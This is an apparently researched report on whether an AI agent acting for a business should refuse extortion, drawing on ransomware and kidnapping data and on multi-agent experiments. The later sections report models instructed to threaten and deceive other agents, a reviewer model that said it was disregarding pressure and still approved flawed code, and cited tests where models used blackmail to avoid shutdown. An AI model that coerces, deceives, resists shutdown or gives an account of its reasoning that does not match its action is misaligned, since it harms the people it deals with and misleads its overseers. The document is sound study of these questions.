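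A threat also gives the target notice. Anderson observes that threatening to pick someone's pocket is likely to be self-defeating, because the target can then guard her wallet. If a hacker says he will break into the small firm's server next week, the firm has until then to protect it.

Coercive threats are more likely than hard bargains to be bluffs, since the threatener gains nothing by carrying them out except the effect on other victims. A supplier with a better buyer, however, will almost certainly leave. So if an agent mistakes a hard bargain for a coercive threat and refuses, its principal will probably lose the deal, whereas refusing a real extortionist may do her no harm.

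### What mistakes cost

Suppose the manufacturer's agent meets 100 ultimatums a year, of which 10 are coercive and 90 are hard bargains worth accepting. Under a no-concession policy, it recognizes and refuses all 10 coercive threats but also wrongly refuses 10% of the hard bargains, losing nine deals. Each deal would have been worth $20,000 to the manufacturer, even on the other side's terms. Conceding to a coercive threat costs $30,000, and refusing one costs $40,000 on average, after allowing for bluffs.

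An agent that always conceded would lose $300,000 a year to the 10 threats. An agent that refused would lose $180,000 a year on the nine deals, plus $40,000 for each threat that people still made. Refusing would therefore lose less only if it deterred more than seven of the 10 threats. If the agent never mistook a hard bargain for a threat, it would only have to deter more than a quarter of them.

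| Share of hard bargains wrongly refused | Deals lost in a year, on average | Share of threats the policy must deter to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25% |
| 2% | 1.8 | 34% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 48% |
| 10% | 9 | 70% |
| 15% | 13.5 | 93% |

If the agent wrongly refuses more than about 17% of hard bargains, even perfect deterrence can't make up for the lost deals. The same is true at a 10% error rate if each deal is worth more than about $33,000. These errors are costly because hard bargains are much more common than threats, and refusing them doesn't make them rarer. If the policy deters seven threats, the agent refuses three real threats and nine hard bargains, so three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes.

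A more cautious agent could refuse only when the evidence is clear. Suppose it recognizes eight of the 10 threats, concedes to the other two, and wrongly refuses only one hard bargain. The policy then has to deter only about 26% of threats to break even, but a fifth of the threats made would succeed. On the earlier figures, that is too few for the supplier to profit from its ultimatum but enough for a ransomware gang, which needs to succeed only about 14% of the time. The agent can therefore concede to suppliers when the evidence is unclear, but it needs to refuse more readily when someone has broken into its principal's computers.

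Lost deals are also easy to overlook. The owner of the small firm will notice if she loses her files because the agent refused a ransom, but she may never hear that it turned away a good supplier. Her consent to refusing extortion doesn't cover turning down contracts she would have wanted, so the agent should show her doubtful demands before it answers. This may mean missing a deadline, but a supplier will often still want to sell after his stated deadline has passed.

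## Whether refusal reduces threats: the evidence from ransom

An agent can recognize every coercive threat correctly and still harm its principals by refusing, if refusal doesn't make threats rarer. For the small firm with the locked files, a no-concession policy has to prevent more than 40% of attacks to be worth adopting, or about 27% if each attack also does $500,000 of damage that no payment can undo. Ransomware and kidnapping have the most recorded cases of any kind of extortion, so they offer the best test of whether refusal can prevent that many attacks.

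### What refusal depends on

Refusal deters a threatener only if he chooses targets by what he expects them to pay, knows this target's policy, and believes the target will follow it. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, shows how each condition can fail. He began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in the early 1970s and later helped families and companies negotiate ransoms.

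Using a terrorism database, Jenkins counted 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals carried out 18 of these kidnappings and probably didn't understand American policy. The database doesn't identify the kidnappers in another 118 cases, but Jenkins thinks most were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from the government or the victim's family.

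Kidnappers also had reason to doubt the policy. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists since 1973, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. The government has generally let families and employers pay ransoms. A ransomware gang could likewise believe the small firm's agent will refuse but expect the owner to overrule it.

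Refusal deters a gang only if all of these conditions hold, so its effect can be small even when each condition is fairly common. Suppose 60% of attacks come from gangs that choose victims by expected payment, 70% of those gangs know the firm's policy, and 70% of those that know the policy believe it. If every gang that meets all the conditions stays away, attacks fall by only 29%. For attacks to fall by 40%, each share would have to be about 74%.

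### Ransomware payments and attacks

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely cited totals for ransomware payments. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that payments fell 8%, from $892 million in 2024 to $820 million in 2025, while the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose 50%, to a record high. The fall in payments may disappear, because the company expects to raise the 2025 total to $900 million or more as it traces more payments. It raised its 2024 total from $813 million in the same way.

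The longer trend is clearer. Chainalysis's total for ransomware payments peaked at $1.23 billion in 2023, according to MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025*. Treasury figures summarized by the law firm Orrick (2025) show that American banks and other financial firms also reported the most ransomware that year, with 1,512 incidents and $1.1 billion in payments.

Chainalysis also estimates the share of victims who pay, which Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives as 78.9% in 2022 and 72.2% in 2023. The table compares the later years with the share of Coveware's clients who paid, which Veeam reports by quarter.

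| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million so far | No figure yet |
| Victims who paid (Chainalysis) | 63.8% | 28.8% | No figure yet |
| Clients who paid (Coveware) | 25–36% | 20–27% | 23%, then 19% |
| Victims gangs claimed on their websites | – | 50% more than in 2024 | No figure yet |

The two companies roughly agree about 2025 but not about 2024, so the sudden drop in Chainalysis's series may be partly due to how it counts victims. Veeam warns that Coveware's cases aren't a representative sample either. The Sophos (2026) survey of 17 countries shows no sign of a collapse in payments, since 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of roughly 50%.

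Estimates of how often victims pay are lowest when they rely on public statements. DCOD (2026), a cybersecurity news site, describes a count of more than 9,500 incidents since 2018. In 1,748 of them the victim's decision became public, and 244 of those victims, or 14%, had paid. But companies have more reason to publicize a refusal than a payment. New laws against paying may also lead more victims to announce a refusal without changing what most victims do.

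### Why the trend doesn't settle the question

If refusal deterred gangs quickly, attacks should have fallen as fewer victims paid. The 50% rise in claimed victims doesn't prove that attacks rose instead, because gangs post victims' names mainly to pressure those who haven't paid. The number of posts can rise simply because more victims refuse.

Suppose gangs attacked 1,000 firms in both 2024 and 2025, and named every firm that refused to pay and none that paid. At Chainalysis's payment rates, the number of firms named would have almost doubled, from 362 to 712. Under the same naming rule, a rise of only 50% in named firms would mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter. This is an extreme case, because gangs do name some victims who pay. Chainalysis's payment rate probably depends on the same counts of claimed victims. Some groups also repost old victims or copy names from other gangs'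 sites, according to Arete, a response firm that Chainalysis quotes. We therefore can't be sure that attacks rose by close to 50%.

Even accurate counts of payments and attacks wouldn't show why they changed. Better backups make it easier to refuse, and better security stops some attacks before they do much harm, so both payments and attacks could fall without refusals deterring any gang. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models firms' decisions to invest in backups, partly to study how far backups across whole industries could deter attacks. But a firm with good backups refuses because it doesn't need the key, so even if its refusal helped deter attacks, that wouldn't show that firms without backups should refuse too.

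Large gangs broke up after police action in the same years, and Chainalysis cites counts of as many as 85 active extortion groups. Starting an attack also became much cheaper. Criminals called initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access, and the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. More gangs with cheaper access could easily have outweighed any deterrent effect of lower payment rates.

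Gangs care about how much an attack earns, which can rise even as the share of victims who pay falls. Coveware reports that between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of its clients who paid fell from 23% to 19%, while the average payment rose 176%, to about $1.88 million. Multiplying the share who paid by the average payment gives criminals about $157,000 per case in the first quarter and $357,000 in the second. The median payment halved to $150,000, so a few very large payments account for the increase. A gang that hopes for one of those can keep attacking even if most victims refuse.

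Returns seem to have fallen over 2025 as a whole. Gangs took in 8% less money and claimed 50% more victims, so they earned 39% less per claimed victim, or about a third less if total payments reach $900 million. The true fall is smaller if the extra claims are mostly victims who would previously have paid in private. If lower returns do drive gangs out of business, it may take longer than a year.

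#### How gangs choose their victims

Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between gangs that attack medium-sized companies in bulk and gangs that spend heavily to break into particular large ones. The group Akira attacked record numbers of victims in July and August 2025 by exploiting a single vulnerability. Its demands are usually low, and more of its victims pay than average. Akira would have attacked a firm with the vulnerable software even if the firm had a no-concession policy.

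Chainalysis likewise calls ransomware criminals highly opportunistic, and some of the 38 people at the RUSI workshop said the same. According to Help Net Security, the participants were mostly senior security staff, incident responders, insurers and lawyers. They work on these attacks, but they were giving their opinions of the British ban rather than measuring its effects.

Gangs seem to notice which kinds of victim pay. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, which collected the figures on claimed victims, told Chainalysis that gangs are turning to small and medium-sized businesses because they assume these pay faster. Gangs can act on this assumption without knowing any one firm's policy, so a small firm that refuses every ransom could still attract attacks because other small firms pay.

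Silent Ransom, the group that extorts law firms, is more selective. Its members phone employees and pose as technical support, and some have walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. This takes enough effort that the group might avoid a firm it was sure would refuse to pay.

Gangs can also respond to refusals by changing the threat. Backups help when files are locked but not when they are stolen, and 76% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved theft. Arete says some groups have reacted to lower payments by contacting victims' employees and customers. If such harassment cost the small firm another $250,000 whenever it refused, but nothing when it paid, refusal would have to prevent 52% of attacks instead of 40%.

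#### North Carolina and Florida

For several years, North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying ransoms, so they ought to provide a better test. A North Carolina official told The Record that the state's ban discourages criminals from seeking money from public bodies there. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of attacks before and after either ban.

*Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, a commentary, takes the opposite view. It argues that gangs look for vulnerable systems regardless of which state those systems are in. It points out that American mayors pledged in 2019 not to pay ransoms, and that attacks on towns and cities then increased. But attacks might have increased anyway, and a pledge is easier to break than a law.

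A proper comparison would track similar public bodies in neighboring states over the same years, since attacks rise and fall for many reasons. It would also need many cases. If gangs attacked an average of 20 public bodies a year in one state, a 40% reduction would mean eight fewer attacks, but chance alone would produce a fall at least that large from one year to the next more than one time in ten.

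Gangs may also doubt that public bodies will refuse. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government organizations paid, the highest share of any sector. A gang that councils usually pay has little reason to check whether its next target is in a state that bans payment, such as North Carolina.

### Kidnapping and national policies

Researchers have studied deterrence more directly in kidnapping, because governments have followed different policies for decades. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that concessions matter. It compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Spain. Its statistical model allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at certain dates and estimates how kidnappers'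 successes in negotiation affected later kidnappings.

Between 2001 and 2013, these successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. We can convert these increases into the reduction a country gets by refusing rather than conceding. If conceding raises kidnappings by 64%, for instance, a country that would have 100 kidnappings of its citizens if it refused would have 164 if it conceded, so refusing prevents 64 of the 164, or 39%.

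| Period | Increase from concessions | Equivalent reduction from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2013 | 64–87% | 39–47% |
| 1978–2013 | 26–57% | 21–36% |

Refusal would come close to or exceed the 40% that the small firm needs if we use the later period, but would fall short if we use the longer one. The comparison is only rough, because the estimates are of how successful negotiations affect terrorist kidnappings, not of what happens when a ransomware victim changes its policy completely.

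The countries also differed less in behavior than in reputation. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans from 2001 to 2013, compared with 23.8% for citizens of the ten countries thought to pay. From 1978 to 2000, the rate was slightly higher for Americans, at 23.1% compared with 20.2%. Kidnappers in that earlier period had no reason to believe that taking an American was less rewarding, which may be why the estimates for the longer period are lower.

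#### Why other researchers doubt deterrence

Jenkins found no clear change in kidnappings of Americans after the government announced its policy of refusing ransom. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. The numbers mostly rose and fell with wars and crime in particular places, such as Lebanon in the 1980s and Colombia in the 1990s. Americans were still the most frequent victims, followed by the British, whose government also refuses.

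The think tank New America reached a similar conclusion from later cases in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which covers 1,185 Western hostages whom terrorists, militants and pirates took abroad after 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British, and there was no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

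These totals don't account for how many citizens of each country the kidnappers could reach. The United States has about five times the population of France but had only 1.6 times as many hostages. This doesn't establish deterrence, because a fair comparison would use the number of Americans and French working in places like Iraq and Niger. Jenkins notes that kidnappers in North Africa may take more French people simply because more of them live there.

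Conceding could also encourage kidnappings even if kidnappings of Americans never fell, because a country that keeps refusing may only prevent an increase. For the small firm, the relevant comparison is between the attacks it would suffer if it refused and those it would suffer if it paid. Brandt and colleagues tried to measure this kind of difference. Jenkins himself considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it.

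Brazil's experience gives some support to this view. Its government released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 in June 1970 to free the German ambassador, and later 70 to free the Swiss ambassador. But guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped people partly for publicity, and they continued even though the government refused their demands. An agent's refusal would likewise fail to deter someone who mainly wants attention.

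#### Secret payments and missing cases

Secrecy makes all of these comparisons less reliable. Governments that pay ransoms usually deny it, so researchers rely on press reports to decide which ones do. PBS notes that New America counted only cases that became public. If a company quietly pays to free an employee after a week, the kidnapping may never become public. The data would then undercount kidnappings of citizens from countries where this happens often, which could hide the effect of paying.

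There may be many missing cases. New America cites an American government unit that said it had overseen the release of about 100 hostages since 2015, a quarter of them from terrorist groups. New America could identify only about six Americans freed in roughly the same period. If many of the others came home after private payments, the public cases make American hostages look worse off than they are.

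#### What happens to the hostages

Refusal is much more clearly linked to what happens after a kidnapping. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union outside Britain went free, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

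We can apply the ratio condition to these figures by counting the hostages who don't go free. If a policy of paying leads to 100 kidnappings, 19 hostages remain captive or die. If 75% of hostages remain captive or die under a policy of refusing, that policy does better only if it cuts kidnappings to about 25, a reduction of three-quarters. Even the most favorable estimate from Brandt and colleagues is far smaller.

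This probably overstates the harm of refusing, because some of the difference between nationalities comes from the kidnappers' hatred of particular countries. A West Point study that Jenkins discusses found that jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6%, even though Britain's policy was the same in both cases. Rescue attempts may also explain some of the difference. The hostage was killed in 20% of attempts to rescue people held by jihadists, and Christopher Mellon, New America's lead researcher, told PBS that some countries that pay lack the military capacity to attempt rescues.

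In 2010, President Sarkozy resolved that France would pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that decision. Because France also attempted more rescues, we can't attribute all of those deaths to refusal. The calculation also leaves out victims of terrorist attacks funded by ransoms. Preventing such attacks is now a large part of the American case for refusing.

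#### Moving the threat to someone else

When refusal works, threateners may choose other targets. Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands in the 1970s, and guerrillas began targeting business executives instead of officials. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusals may have protected its officials without reducing the number of kidnappings.

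A ban on all ransom payments should prevent this, but Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia tried such bans for a time with little apparent effect. He thinks kidnappings fall mainly when police catch kidnappers and break up their groups. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is less common because kidnappers usually go to prison.

### Could refusal prevent 40% of attacks?

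The small firm probably couldn't achieve this on its own. Gangs that attack in bulk don't learn its policy before they break in, and access costs them so little that they have hardly any reason to. If these gangs carry out 70% of the attacks on small firms, deterring all the selective gangs would prevent only 30%. That reduction would be enough if each attack did $500,000 of unavoidable damage, but achieving it would require every selective gang to know the policy and believe it.

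A single large law firm has a better chance of deterring Silent Ransom, which chooses its targets carefully. The firm could announce that it never pays, and its earlier refusals would be easier to find. The manufacturer is in a better position still, because it negotiates with the same supplier every year, and the supplier will remember what happened last time.

If all the clients of one provider refuse, they might reach 40%, provided gangs can tell who they are. A gang usually explores a network after breaking in, before it locks any files. If it can see that the firm uses an agent that never pays, it can move on to another network. It might also pay a broker less for access to such a firm. Brokers already charge much more for access that gives control of a large company's systems, so buyers consider what a victim is worth. But there is no evidence yet that any gang checks which agent a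 victim uses, and a gang that has already got in might steal the data anyway.

If gangs can't tell which firms use the agent, its provider would have to make ransomware unprofitable in general. In 2025 the median payment that Chainalysis traced was $59,556. If an attack costs $5,000, it is profitable on average when more than 8.4% of victims pay that amount. With 28% of victims paying, the provider would need about 70% of all firms as clients to bring the rate down to 8.4%. If a few very large payments raised the mean above the median, the provider would need even more clients.

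A country has the best chance of making its policy known, and a gang can easily tell which country a victim is in. If Brandt and colleagues' later estimates applied to ransomware, a country that refused consistently could expect to prevent 39% to 47% of attacks. But terrorists have more reason to care about a hostage's nationality than a gang that attacks every computer with a certain flaw. Britain's ban would also leave most businesses free to pay. A 40% reduction seems possible for the bodies the ban covers if gangs come to regard them as worthless targets, but much less likely for the country as a whole. It would still be far below the 93% reduction that the hospital in the earlier example would need to benefit from the ban.

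A complete ban on ransom payments in the United States, which gangs attack more than any other country, would take away more of their income and be harder for them to ignore. But gangs would take the ban seriously only once enough victims had obeyed it. The victims attacked in those first years would bear the losses before anyone knew whether the ban worked.

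## How current AI agents respond to threats

A no-concession policy requires an agent that keeps to it when threatened. Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to threats from other agents, how they bargain, and what they conclude about problems in decision theory. None of these experiments involves an agent that controls its principal's money and receives a ransom demand, so any prediction of what the small firm's agent would do has to rely on results from other tasks.

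### Threats over a meeting time

Smith and colleagues built five simulated workplaces and put two agents in each. In three of them, one agent asks the other, a reviewer, to approve a software feature that breaks European data protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. In the fourth, the earlier example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their users. In the fifth, two agents do research side by side, and one tries to draw the other into a different project using persuasion but not threats.

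In the first four, the researchers told the influencing agent to persuade, deceive or coerce its target, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. A threat in words alone would be easy to ignore, so they gave the coercing agent tools that changed the simulation. For example, it could report the reviewer or a named scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. The target received an alert each time, so after one report it had good reason to believe a threat to file another.

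The scheduling task comes closest to a threat against a principal. Each user has one preferred hour, when the other user is already booked, and exactly one hour suits them both. Without pressure, the assistants nearly always agreed on an acceptable hour. The coercing assistant could file a bad review of the other user and report the other assistant for misconduct. It got its user's preferred hour in 53.5% of runs, up from 2.7%, but 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting. Lying worked better, getting the preferred hour in 69.7% of runs and leaving only 13.4% without a meeting.

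The influencing assistant scored 1 point for its preferred hour, 0.5 for another acceptable hour, and nothing for a booked hour or no meeting. Coercion raised its average score only from 0.51 to 0.54, but the three target models responded very differently. The scores in this table are approximate.

| Target under coercion | Gave up the hour | No meeting | Coercing assistant's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
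| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | 0.80 |

An assistant that holds out instead of compromising gains half a point if the target gives way and loses half a point otherwise. Holding out therefore raises its expected score only against targets that give way more than half the time. It was the better choice against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini, but a serious mistake against Sonnet. A threatener who knew which model he faced would have reason to leave Sonnet's users alone, which is what a no-concession policy is meant to achieve.

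The experiment can't show that he would leave them alone, because the researchers had forbidden the coercing assistant to give up its preferred hour or suggest another. It was a committed threatener, and it usually deadlocked with stubborn targets. The number of deadlocks is probably also too high, because the coercion runs mistakenly stopped after 8 messages instead of 12, and every run without a meeting had reached the 8-message limit. With more messages, some pairs might have compromised, and Sonnet might have given way more often.

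#### Threats or stubbornness?

The coercing assistants may have won mainly because they refused to change their position. The instruction to coerce raised the share of scheduling runs with a stated threat by only about 43 percentage points. Runs in which the assistants made a threat and followed the other instructions scored slightly below the baseline on average.

The clearest example is Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the coercing assistant. It made a stated threat in only 4 of its 2,240 coercion runs across the scheduling and review tasks, yet it averaged more than 0.9 points against Gemma. Gemma was giving up its user's time to an assistant that simply insisted. Gemma's user needed an assistant that bargained better, and a policy of never conceding to threats wouldn't have helped her because there was usually no threat to refuse.

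When Sonnet was the target, it never gave up the hour to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or Grok 4.20 in 100 runs with each, but it gave up the hour to GPT-5.4 about 37% of the time. Gemini and Grok had made threats in every run of the review tasks, while GPT-5.4 had been more restrained, so Sonnet may resist open threats better than quiet pressure. However, Kimi K2.6 threatened almost as often as Gemini and still had some success against Sonnet.

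Neither user had chosen how their assistant would respond to a threat. The threatened assistant was told to propose its user's preferred hour and represent her preferences accurately, and it had no tool for consulting her. Whether she lost that hour or the whole meeting depended mostly on which company's model she happened to use. A provider can therefore impose something close to a policy on its users without intending to.

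### Reviewers under pressure

Coercion had less effect in the three review tasks. The instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points, from about 8% to 14%, compared with 18.9 points for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Coercion made no detectable difference in the data protection task, but it raised approval by 13.9 points for the flawed code and 8.6 for the scientific report.

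Even this small rise can't be credited to threats alone. The reviewer had more chances to approve in coercion runs, because the agent could keep trying after a rejection, while baseline runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. In 42% of the coercion runs, the agent also made a false claim. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came at the reviewer's first reply or after the agent had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these tasks, yet it won approval 18% of the time, as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs.

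None of the reviewers gave a threat as the reason in their approval messages. The arguments may have persuaded them or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, given them the kind of excuse for backing down that Schelling described. A model's account of its decision isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Rejections were more explicit. The reviewer named the coercion in 80% of rejections that followed a threat, and in 77% it said the threat had no bearing on its assessment. Sonnet did both in almost every rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in only 60%.

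An agent reviewing code can ignore a threat because the threat doesn't change whether the code is flawed. An agent handling a ransom demand can't ignore the threat, because the possible harm to its principal is the main thing it has to assess. A small firm's agent might reliably ignore pressure to approve bad code and still have no settled response to a gang that has locked the firm's files.

These rejections didn't come from a no-concession policy either. Someone with such a policy would refuse because of the threat, even if she might have granted the same request had it been made politely. No reviewer rejected a request because someone had tried to coerce it, although in 13% of its rejections Sonnet added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

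An agent that says it is ignoring pressure may still approve what it should reject. In one code review, Sonnet quoted the rule that urgency and business pressure are irrelevant, wrote that it was disregarding all such arguments, and then approved the flawed code. It may have been sincere and found the technical arguments convincing. But a provider that judged the model's firmness by its written explanation would have counted this run as a success.

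### Which models made threats

The models that played the coercing agent differed from one another even more than the targets did. This table covers the review tasks, where the researchers instructed every model to coerce.

| Model | Runs with a stated threat | Threatened a third person | Refused to coerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 87% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 74% | 1% |
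| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1% | 0% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 0% | 95% |

In about a quarter of its runs, all in the code review task, each Claude model used a tool that could punish the reviewer. The models almost always used it to record that the review was holding up a release, which is a routine step and only arguably coercive.

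Their reluctance to make threats gives other people limited protection, because someone who wants an agent to make threats can choose a model that will. A supplier that planned to threaten the manufacturer's agent could have chosen from four of these six models.

These models were following instructions. In earlier tests that Smith and colleagues cite, models in imaginary companies used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and models in war games made threats and carried them out. The researchers also cite a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers, which any agent with a no-concession policy must do.

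Threats can also affect a model's work when it has nothing to concede. Samancioglu (2025) put six kinds of threat into prompts for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini and collected 3,390 responses. The threats sometimes distorted how certain the answers sounded and sometimes improved measured performance, by as much as 1,336%. A gain that large probably means the measure started close to zero. Still, an agent that reads a frightening ransom note may assess the firm's options differently from one that reads the same facts in neutral language.

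### Ultimatums and prices

The ultimatum game is a simple test of whether a model will refuse an offer even when refusing leaves it worse off. With only one round, a responder can't benefit from a reputation for rejecting low offers, so a purely selfish CDT agent would accept any positive amount. People and models both often reject low offers.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) used language models to imitate people with varied social backgrounds. In a single round, the average offer was 41 out of 100, and responders were much more likely to reject low offers. But the aim was to reproduce human behavior, and a model that turns down money while playing an indignant person might accept it while acting for the small firm.

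Instructions can remove a model's willingness to refuse. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximizers, and that results vary with the model and the prompt. If a provider trains its model to refuse extortion and a business then tells the model to maximize profit in every transaction, the model could treat that instruction as a reason to pay, even if the business didn't intend to change how it handles threats.

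Models also vary in how firmly they bargain in ordinary haggling. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could agree on any price between $225,000 and $235,000, and people usually settled near the middle. People scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on an index of how rigidly negotiators held to their price. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.04 and tended to yield too early, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.71 as a seller. These are small, older models and nobody threatened them, but the results suggest that a model's firmness may have little to do with any strategy its principal would choose.

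Instructions mattered in the surrogate-goal experiment too, where Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell the models in detail when to concede.

### What models conclude about decision theory

A model's views on decision theory might help predict whether it would keep to a policy. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

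CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. FDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend taking only the closed box. An agent following EDT judges an act by how good the news would be if she learned she had chosen it. Learning that she had taken only the closed box would be good news, because it suggests that the predictor put the million in it.

In December 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors published a set of questions about problems of this kind. According to the blog post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, they found that models were more likely to take one box if they did well on the questions with correct answers, or on general tests of ability. In another writer's informal test in June 2025, every model took one box. The blog post reports a later test of models that were current in early 2026, which added the case of a lesion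 that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The models took one box and chose to smoke.

FDT recommends both of these choices. EDT, at least in its simplest form, advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. But language models have presumably read many discussions of these problems, so they may only be repeating the most popular answers. Such repetition is less likely on DTBench, a newer test, because most of its questions are original. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

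More capable models also seem to favor EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes this finding from Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

Favoring EDT wouldn't make an agent refuse a ransom. Once the note has arrived, the agent's choice gives it no further evidence about whether the gang would send one. Leaving later attacks aside, an EDT agent compares $600,000 with $1,000,000 and pays, as a CDT agent does. A model could therefore take one box every time in Newcomb's problem and still pay every ransom, so to find out whether it reasons by FDT, we would have to ask it about a threat that has already arrived, as in Mechanical Blackmail.

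#### Acting on those views

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models behave as though their choices are linked to those of similar agents. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%.

When no similarity was stated, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of them moved from always defecting to always cooperating, with most of the change complete by 60% to 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, then returned to defecting as similarity rose further. No standard theory recommends that pattern. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten runs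 at each level.

Wording also affected whether models cooperated. Some cooperated much less when told about differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. A policy of refusing threats would be of little use if it depended on details like these, because the threatener chooses the wording.

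Two models in this experiment were also targets in the scheduling task. GPT-5.4 mini always defected in this experiment, as CDT recommends, and gave up its user's preferred hour in 73% of the coercion runs. Gemma 4 31B cooperated fully with players it believed were very similar to itself, yet gave up the hour even more often. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but Gemma's behavior suggests that a model can treat its choices as linked to those of similar agents and still yield under pressure.

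### Testing whether a refusal would hold

A provider that wants to promise that its agent won't yield to threats needs to know how often the agent concedes. The lower the concession rate must be, the more tests the provider needs. In the earlier examples, a ransomware gang broke even if the agent conceded about 14% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, the provider needs about 20 test runs with no concessions. It needs about 1,000 for the private photographs, where the limit was 0.3%, and about 6,000 for the leak of data a gang already holds, where the limit was 0.05%.

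If Sonnet behaved the same way over ransoms as it did over a meeting time, its 100 runs without giving way to Gemini would therefore be enough for the ransomware case but far too few for the photographs.

An average across opponents can also mislead. Sonnet's overall concession rate of 13% is just below the ransomware limit, but its rate against GPT-5.4 was 37%. Since threateners can practice against the model, the provider should judge the policy by its worst result. It should also repeat the tests with the instructions that businesses give their agents, including any instructions to maximize profit.

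The models might also recognize that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues gave the agents neutral job titles but didn't otherwise control for this, and they note that recognizing a test could make models behave better or worse than in real use. A convincing simulation of the small firm would need realistic accounts, a ransom note that arrives during routine work, and a way to reach the owner. Researchers could then measure how often the agent asks her before it pays the gang or gives a final refusal.
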